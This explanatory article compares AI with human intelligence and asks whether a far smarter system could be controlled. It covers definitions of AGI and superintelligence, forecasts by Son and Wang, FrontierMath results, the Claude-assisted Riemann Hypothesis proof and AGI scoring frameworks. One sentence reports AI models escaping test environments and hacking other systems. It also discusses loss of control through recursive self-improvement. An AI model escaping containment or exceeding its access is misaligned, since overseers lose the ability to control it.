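# How AI Compares with Human Intelligence, and Whether a System "100 Times Smarter" Could Be Managed

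## The two questions, and who says AI will be many times smarter than people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, and people have compared these machines with the human mind for as long as the field has existed. By late 2026 the comparison had become a public dispute over two questions. The first is how present systems, especially large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, compare with people. The second is whether people could manage a system far smarter than any person, if someone built one. Managing it would mean giving it its goals, checking its work, correcting its mistakes and switching it off when they chose.

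Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who works on AI, said current systems were better than people at speaking 200 languages and extremely good at mathematics, but "ways below human level" at certain other tasks. Yet in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026, he put the chance that people lose control within a few decades at well above 50% if companies race without restraint to build billions of superintelligent robots. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Her assessment is compatible with Tegmark's forecast, which concerns machines that might be built later.

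### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Writers disagree about which humans it has to match, and some say it must surpass them. Two *Fortune* articles about the same businessman, published nine months apart, define it differently. Taylor (2023), in *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*, described AGI as smarter than people and able to outperform them in a broad range of tasks. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, required only that it be smarter than the average human. Such differences affect whether a given model counts as AGI. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Mitchell reached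 the opposite conclusion the same month.

TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* traces the idea of superintelligence to the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Most later writers start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Neither Good nor Bostrom specified how many times smarter than people such a system would be.

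Others have since added to the meaning of "superintelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban it, called it "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", in a post that Axios quoted. That definition rules out managing a superintelligence, since a mind that people could control would not count as one. Hector Zenil of King's College London, who led a team that designed a test for superintelligence, said in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that he means a system that flawlessly picks out the key features of data and predicts whatever is predictable. By definition, no human meets this absolute standard. He added that there is no clear boundary between AGI and superintelligence.

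Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It differs from control, since a well-aligned system would need little restraint, and people might still contain a badly aligned one if they could outwit it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, doubts that people could outwit such a system. In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems, he said people would not keep control by "just outthinking them so they can't escape" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). Hinton did not say how many times smarter AI would be, but if control depends on outthinking the machine, it fails once the machine thinks even slightly better than people do.

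Recursive self-improvement is the process in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, explains it with an imaginary company whose internal model is better at improving AI than the company's top researchers. The company would then have a strong incentive to automate its research, because the model can work around the clock and can be copied. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running one, so the hardware that trained one automated researcher could then run many copies of it.

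### Which human?

"Human level" means nothing definite until someone says which human. At least four yardsticks are in use, and they lie far apart.

The median adult is the person whom half of all adults outperform. An expert is far above that person in one field and often close to the median outside it. A third yardstick combines the abilities of the best person in each field. No living individual matches it, since nobody is the best at number theory, surgery and translation all at once. The last is humanity as a whole, whose members divide labour and check one another's work. Tegmark used this last yardstick when he told CBS News that an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, smarter than "all 8 billion of us" together would certainly count as superintelligence. His example doesn't rule out less capable systems.

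His example of 200 languages shows that the result can depend on whom the system is compared with. A system that speaks 200 languages outdoes the median adult, the professional interpreter and probably every individual who has ever lived, but people collectively speak all 200 and many more.

People often use different yardsticks for very capable AI without saying so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", a phrase that Lockwood quotes. This allows for some people to be smarter than AI and for people to remain better at some things. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argued in lectures that November that the world could soon hold billions of AI agents that surpass the best humans at almost everything (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the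 alarm*). This is the composite yardstick. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that AI models are now smarter than top scientists, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*. He was comparing AI with experts in one line of work.

A Future of Life Institute petition to halt the development of superintelligence defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This could mean outperforming each person individually or outperforming everyone working together, which would require a far more capable system.

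### The multiples, from 2017 to 2025

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has put numbers on the gap more persistently than anyone else in this history. He gave an early one on 27 February 2017 at the Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's trade show in Barcelona, but reporters there recorded it differently. Reuters' *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM’s Internet of Things Business* (2017) described his 30-year vision of an artificial brain with an IQ of 10,000, compared with 100 for the average human. Total Telecom (2017) gave the same two numbers. The Japan Times (2017) and Futurism also reported an IQ of 10,000, but for a single computer chip. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, wrote that a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human, which would be 100,000. The safer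 reading is 10,000, because Pressman was paraphrasing and the other four reports agree on that figure.

Ten thousand divided by 100 is 100, so Son's forecast implies a machine "100 times" the average person. The ratio is arithmetic on his numbers, and he framed the comparison as one between two IQ scores. It also depends on the human in the denominator. Futurism put the IQ of the most intelligent person in the world at roughly 200, and against that person the same chip comes out at 50 times. (Whether anyone may divide IQ scores at all is a further problem.)

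A January 2022 article in the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* gave a larger figure, predicting that AI would be "a billion times smarter than the human brain" by the middle of the century. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, replied in *Superintelligence* that the best AI researchers could not seriously make such predictions except as part of a science fiction film, and that researchers had no consensus on the future pace of progress.

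In May 2023, Hinton said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, knows "hundreds of times more" than any single human, as Fortune (2023) reported. Because the model has this knowledge with only up to a trillion connections, while the brain has about 100 trillion, he suggested that it might have a much better learning algorithm than people do. His multiple describes knowledge and doesn't support a claim that AI is hundreds of times more intelligent, since a large encyclopedia also holds far more facts than any reader without being considered smarter.

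At a SoftBank conference in Tokyo on 4 October 2023, Son said that AI would be 10 times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030, Taylor reported. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders that realizing artificial superintelligence was his only focus. He now put the figure at 10,000 times. The headline of Daniel's article compares the machine with "a human", but the text compares it with the most intelligent person on the planet.

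On 5 December 2025, Son met South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul. "They will be 10,000 times smarter than us," he told Lee, according to RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*. Financial News' *Masayoshi Son* (2025), a Korean report of the same meeting, says he defined superintelligence as intelligence 10,000 times greater than that of the human brain. In a later Financial News (2025) account, he stressed that he did not mean ten or twenty times.

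These claims differ in both what the number means and who AI is compared with. In 2017 "10,000" was a score, but by 2024 it was a multiple. The comparison also changed from the average person to the whole species to, in one version, the cleverest individual alive. If intelligence simply added up across people, which nobody has shown, the 2023 forecast of 10 times all of humanity would mean about 80 billion times one person, far more than the forecast that followed it. It seems unlikely that Son had lowered his expectations. He was probably using each number to convey "enormously more" rather than to give a measurement.

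### Wang's post of 22 November 2026

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its Superintelligence Labs, published a long post on X on 22 November 2026 that began, "Superintelligence is arriving." According to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help, a claim that other mathematicians had not yet verified.

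Wang recalled that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model began to master the hardest problems of a mathematics competition for American high-school students. In his view, these problems demand more raw intellect than most engineers or business people need in their daily work. The models still lacked knowledge of particular fields, context and practical know-how, but he wrote that over the next two years developers closed enough of those gaps to leave coding "nearly solved" and to produce extremely powerful cyber capabilities. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis". He concluded that models will be able to automate AI research, so recursive self-improvement can begin. Progress in nearly every field could then run faster than people can understand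 or monitor, he argued.

Wang wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". In the text TheWrap printed, he then called it "equally hard to imagine" humanity keeping control with a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

He gave no unit for the 1,000 and did not say which humans he meant. He also did not predict in that sentence that anyone would build such a system. "Hard to imagine" is weaker than ETV Bharat's paraphrase, in which control becomes "nearly impossible". The first half of the warning does not depend on a multiple, because it concerns a process that people cannot follow, however clever its products are.

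Wang criticized as "lazy thinking" the view in his industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left to solve, and he wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." After a day of alarmed reactions he added that "this path is not inevitable", and he pointed to Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and to a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for AI companies to spend most of their computing power on serving customers. Members of Congress took a firmer position. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Elon Musk claimed that superintelligence was already here: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," he wrote the same day, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence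 has arrived’*. There is no agreed measure that could settle whether it has arrived or is still to come.

### The same number as promise and as warning

Son presents his prediction as good news. In 2017 he said that AI was "going to be our partner" and would be a risk only if people misused it. In Seoul he compared people to goldfish and a superintelligence to their owner. He told Lee not to worry, since owners try to keep their pets happy and a machine has no need to eat anyone. Lee laughed and said he was now "a bit concerned".

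Son and Wang differ over what people should want from their relationship with a much smarter machine. They drew opposite conclusions, but not because Son's multiple was 10,000 and Wang's was 1,000, since either number would fit either argument. Son offers the reassurance that the machine would treat people kindly, but this leaves the machine in charge. A goldfish with a kind owner is safe for as long as the owner stays kind, and it controls nothing. Wang was asking whether people would still make the decisions. A reader could accept Son's forecast of kindness and still agree with Wang that people would have lost control.

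Son and Wang both have a financial stake in AI. SoftBank is a major backer of OpenAI, and Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. Hinton has said that companies investing in AI have a vested interest in telling the public it will not go rogue, which is a reason to discount Son's reassurance. Wang's warning runs against that interest, though it also promotes his company's technology to investors as close to surpassing everyone.

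## The view that current AI already matches or exceeds human experts

Sam Altman thinks AI overtook the best scientists during 2026. At a conference in Abu Dhabi in early November, he said that AI was mostly less smart than they were at the start of the year, "and now it's mostly smarter than them". According to Landymore, he was arguing at the time that people should stay in charge of the future. By saying "mostly", Altman allowed that scientists may still do better on some tasks, but he didn't say which. In 2025, OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 as having "PhD-level" intelligence, which critics routinely mocked. Landymore is scornful of such claims, but he conceded that this one had "sort of" come true in 2026, after OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

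In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), made the narrower claim that models had recently passed him at three kinds of work. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 often writes a better small block of code than he would. When he gave several models the first week's assignment from a programming course, only Astra passed every hidden test, with code a third as long as the others'. Google's Gemini Neon was the first model to beat him at writing GPU kernels, the low-level routines that make AI chips run fast. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, directing a group of other models, built a better-performing server than he could, "at least with any sort of time control".

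That last phrase comes from chess, where a clock limits the players. Hotz was conceding that with unlimited time he might still do as well. The models that beat him at three tasks also came from three companies, so he was comparing himself with the best of a whole industry. Still, he is an expert judging work he knows well, and he had changed his mind. A few model generations earlier he had expected progress to level off, a view he now calls "dumb".

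### Tests that no person could pass

Altman and Hotz compared AI with people at particular kinds of work, but Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that AI already has general intelligence at a human level. They argued that critics hold machines to tests that no individual human meets. Requiring expert skill in every field, for instance, would disqualify a physicist who can't draft a contract or set a broken bone, yet people still call her generally intelligent. A critic would then need some further reason to count a machine's gaps against it.

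This argument works well against anyone who treats a single failure as proof that AI falls short of human experts. It doesn't by itself show that machines pass a fair test, or establish what a fair test would be. A critic can reply that the gaps in human and machine ability differ in kind, because the physicist could learn to draft a contract if she had to.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined a strong version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against several families of definitions, and only the family based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. His evidence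 dates from 2024 and 2025 and he did all the scoring himself, so his verdicts don't settle how the systems of late 2026 would fare. His more durable point is that saying AI is "better than" a specified group of humans still leaves open which tasks count and how much access and effort each side gets, and Altman specified neither.

### Research mathematics and persuasion

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

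The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the corrections, but not most of it. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had errors, and the best model of 2025 would have answered every one of those problems correctly without the errors, its score would still have been under 50%.

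Mathematicians wrote these problems and knew the answers, so on any single problem Astra could at best match the person who wrote it. No one person is likely to match it on the whole set, because the problems come from many specialties and mathematicians seldom master more than a few. On this test, the model exceeds individual experts in breadth and roughly equals the problem-writers taken together. It also had a good deal of help, because somebody had already chosen questions with definite answers and stated them precisely, which is often a large part of the job in research.

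Persuasion is a useful second case because there is no set of correct answers to score against. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more impressive because donors did more than report a change of opinion. Beating these experts is also stronger evidence than beating volunteers would be. But persuasion can succeed even when the argument is unsound, so the study is evidence of one expert skill and little evidence of good judgment in general. The researchers also chose what the AI argued for, so they were testing how well it pursued a goal people had given it.

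### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The most famous evidence for this view appeared in November 2026 and concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are below any limit. For one million it gives about 78,627, while the true count is 78,498, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected errors of this kind to the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann hypothesized that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. If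 this is true, the error in the prime count never grows much faster than the square root of the limit.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on Anthropic's staff, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November in a four-page note on his website. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that, by his account, the work began in earnest on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November. Alpöge set the direction, starting from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting that behaves much like the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for the whole numbers themselves. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved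 Riemann Hypothesis*. The transformations are theta lifts, which carry a highly symmetric function over to another setting. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested a chain whose length is the square root of a quantity X in the argument.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warned that the description "might make zero sense".

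The only account of who did what is Alpöge's own. He works for the company that sells Claude, and he published in the week its shares began trading, although he called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of the model, and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that he has given no procedure that an ordinary subscriber could repeat. The division of credit is therefore much less certain than the proof, which other people can check without trusting him.

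Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files rather than an ordinary paper. The code is written in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check each step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program, the kernel, checks the proofs from a few basic axioms. The library's five main theorems include the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in regular groups, such as the primes ending in 7. The generalized result doesn't extend to every wider family of L-functions.

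The first news reports called the proof unverified, and Hindustan Times expected the checking to take weeks, but it took a day. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, endorsed a joint statement. It expressed "full confidence" in the proof and certified "both the statement and the proof" as correct, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

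The theorem's statement had to be checked separately, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The communities used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib already defined it. They also had to rule out hidden assumptions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who published a log of his checks, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

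Several programs that other programmers had written independently of Lean's kernel then checked the proof. One of them, nanoda, accepted it in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect argument. A third, lean4lean, ran out of its allotted steps on five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November his log still listed some procedures as unfinished, including a second pass over the complete exported proof by Lean's standard kernel. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof could now be wrong only if all these programs shared a flaw that nobody has noticed.

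The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute wrote these rules "in a pre-AI era". The delay isn't a sign that anyone has found a mistake.

The proof's length made it look more alien than it is. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke, that the real figure was about 60,000, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. Datta reports that one team has already compressed the code to some 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. People couldn't read the first version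 partly because of this padding, which is not evidence of a mind beyond human understanding.

### From solving the problem to being more intelligent

Many people took the proof as evidence of how capable AI is in general. The mathematician Kit Yates expects it to be remembered as the moment when people realized that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest mental pursuit (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). But to conclude from the proof that AI is more intelligent than humans, one has to show that no human had already solved the problem, that the AI did the solving, and that its success carries over to other work.

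A person may also have solved the problem without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a draft proof became public by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the proof credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Masullo said the paper was not ready to submit. If the proof holds up, one person will have reached the same result by a different route, and the advantage of Alpöge and Claude will have been speed, since they took about six weeks. That advantage is enormous and may matter as much as depth in practice, but being faster is different from having thoughts that no human could have.

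It is harder to say whether the AI did the solving. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", and thought it clear that Alpöge had played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore. A rough comparison is an earlier paper on the zeta function, which Anthropic published in August 2026 with the model named as its author. According to the paper's note on contributions, the model produced and verified the argument, while Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation (Claude, 2026). Anthropic said that the new result was an unintended byproduct and that the model couldn't resolve the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude did resolve it three months later with a specialist steering, which suggests the steering mattered. But the company may also have been using a stronger model by then, and nobody has reported a run in which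 Claude attempted the whole problem alone.

Defenders of the view reasonably answer that Alpöge can't have supplied the steps he says he has yet to master, so the model must have done some original work at a level above a professional number theorist's. Doctoral students get credit for their proofs even when a supervisor suggested the problem and a promising approach, and by that standard Claude deserves a large share of the credit. But it would be odd to conclude that a brilliant student is more intelligent than the supervisor who saw which problem was ready to be solved and which old method might solve it. Choosing problems and methods well is part of what makes a scientist great, and here a person made the main choices.

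Another objection is that AI's successes may simply be the problems that happen to suit it, since AI companies announce successes and nobody counts the famous problems that a model tried and failed to solve. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone. He argues that the proof defeats this objection because people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. He notes that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky is right that nobody can say the problem was picked after the fact, but this only answers the concern about selection among mathematical problems, not among fields. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can easily check whether a model has succeeded. Yudkowsky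 himself expects the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test", which is a very large category but doesn't include everything experts do.

Yates likens the proof to Move 37, a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the weakness in the inference. AlphaGo was better at Go than any human, yet few people concluded that it was more intelligent than humans, because it could only play Go. Claude has a much wider range of abilities, and the proof may have required something that Go doesn't. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls a March 2026 remark by Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, that people prize the hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind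 of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. If Tao was right, the model helped to produce a major new idea, but mathematicians can confirm that only by extracting the idea from the code. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, complained that the object of mathematics is to answer "why?" and that the proof doesn't do so at all. Rubinstein has since circulated a draft that explains the methods, so this complaint may not last.

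Alexandr Wang made the most ambitious argument that success in mathematics carries over to everything else. In his 22 November post, where he also warned about losing control, he called the Riemann Hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). By his argument, a system that can solve it must be intelligent enough for easier work, so where models still fall short of experts, they must lack something else. Wang listed "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he seems to mean connecting a model to the tools and data that a job requires. On this view, a model in a new field makes mistakes for the same reason as a genius in her first week at a company, and will improve with experience.

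The argument assumes that all intellectual work lies on one scale of difficulty, so that anyone who can do the hardest tasks can also do the easier ones. This is only loosely true of people, since a great number theorist may be a poor judge of character. It is a riskier assumption about machines, which mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation. Wang also treats know-how as separate from intelligence, yet picking it up quickly from a little experience is much of what people mean when they call a new colleague clever. The genius in her first week learns the job by herself, whereas by Wang's account developers had to close such gaps for the models, over two years.

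He could answer that the name of the missing ingredient doesn't matter as long as developers can keep adding it. Hotz's experience suggests that they largely have for coding. The proof gives much weaker grounds for confidence about fields without quick and reliable tests of success. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

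## The view that current AI still falls short of general human intelligence

People who think AI still falls short of human intelligence mostly accept that it can do remarkable mathematics. To them, general intelligence means breadth or the ability to learn new skills quickly, and success in one field is weak evidence of either. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told the NDTV World Summit that AI capabilities are "spiky". He thinks the models are already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics, yet can lack common sense. He also said that superintelligence could be only a year to 18 months away, so people can think current AI falls short and still expect it to catch up very soon.

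### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify the gap between current AI and general human intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark co-wrote the paper, as did Gary Marcus of New York University, a persistent critic of the AI industry's claims.

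"A Definition of AGI" starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists developed the model by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis to find scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating a list of digits also tend to be good at repeating a list of words, both tasks probably draw on the same ability. The model summarizes more than a century of such studies. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing beneath it, and narrow abilities such as tracing a path through a maze beneath those. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this model.

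From the broad abilities the authors derived ten domains and made each worth 10% of the total.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
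| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
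| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tasks come almost unchanged from tests for people. In one, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 scored zero on the ability this test measures, which is worth one of the ten points for reasoning. Other tasks are better suited to a conversation with a chatbot. To test memory storage, an evaluator might ask the model to recall a grocery list from an earlier session or the ending of a draft novel it read the day before.

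The framework specifies tasks but leaves the questions to evaluators, who can use the best tests available at the time and grade the answers by hand. It recommends rephrasing questions, because AI companies sometimes train models on material very close to a known test. This flexibility makes the score harder to game, but two careful graders can reach different totals for the same model.

GPT-5's 57% is the share of points it earned on a long checklist, with weights chosen by the authors, so it doesn't mean the model has 57% of an educated adult's intelligence. The authors also concede that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree guarantees. Plenty of educated adults would presumably lose points in calculus or music. The definition is still much less demanding than one that requires AI to match the best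 person in every field, since it excludes the combined knowledge of all educated people.

### What a total can hide

In the table, the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero while the total more than doubled. A current model stops learning when its training ends. It can use the information it is given during a conversation, but the model is unchanged afterwards.

A total can hide a gap of this kind completely. Suppose one system earns full marks in nine domains and nothing for memory storage, while another earns nine points out of ten in every domain. Each scores 90%:

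- 9 × 10% + 1 × 0% = 90%
- 10 × 9% = 90%

Anyone who used the two systems as assistants would notice the difference within a week. The evenly able system makes occasional mistakes in every kind of task and learns from them. The other does brilliant work but has to be told again the next day who the clients are. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example, call the condition a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing a system's whole profile along with its total score.

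They also compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. If taken literally, this implies that adding up the scores is the wrong method. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores, each expressed as a fraction of full marks, and takes the tenth root. The evenly able system would still score 90%, but the forgetful one would score zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also both score zero, which would hide the 30 points of real progress between them. A milder change, doubling the weight of memory storage and reducing the other nine weights to fit, would lower GPT-5 to about 51%. No formula is obviously correct, and a reader who sees only "57%" can't tell which one produced it.

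The scores are also old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website, so Astra and other 2026 models have no official total. Reasoning and vision have clearly improved since GPT-5, but a model with no lasting memory can't exceed 90%, even with perfect marks everywhere else.

### Comparing a machine with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes testing real people instead of relying on a written definition of a human, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. Burnell and colleagues object that existing measures, including the ten-domain score, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their paper follows *Levels of AGI*, a framework the company presented in 2023. That framework treated intelligence as a continuous quantity with many dimensions and proposed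 stages on the way to AGI, with higher stages for systems that are both more capable and more general.

The new framework also has ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, such as noticing that it is unsure. Executive functions include planning and holding back an impulse. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones. The framework covers only what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine doesn't need to remember things the way a brain does.

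To compare a system with people, evaluators would first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using unpublished questions, and an independent party would audit the results. They would then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. The sample would match the demographics of the adult population, except that everyone would have at least the equivalent of a high-school education, because real work calls for knowledge that people usually acquire in high school.

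According to the paper, a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would pass this test. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one faculty. The paper also states that a system lagging behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. The complaint that critics ask more of machines than of any individual person applies here too. Still, the rule shows where a system couldn't stand in for an ordinary person, which may be more useful to an employer than the overall verdict.

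The framework has not yet produced results for any real model. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and the authors think existing tests are inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They are also uneasy about their decision to test whole systems, including built-in tools, rather than the bare model, and liken it to concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator. But companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside, and nobody uses the bare model.

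### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI tests and competitions, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He therefore thinks a definition of intelligence should not start from a list of abilities. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at a known task by supplying enough training data. If a person learns a card game in ten minutes and a machine needs a million practice games to play equally well, the person is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

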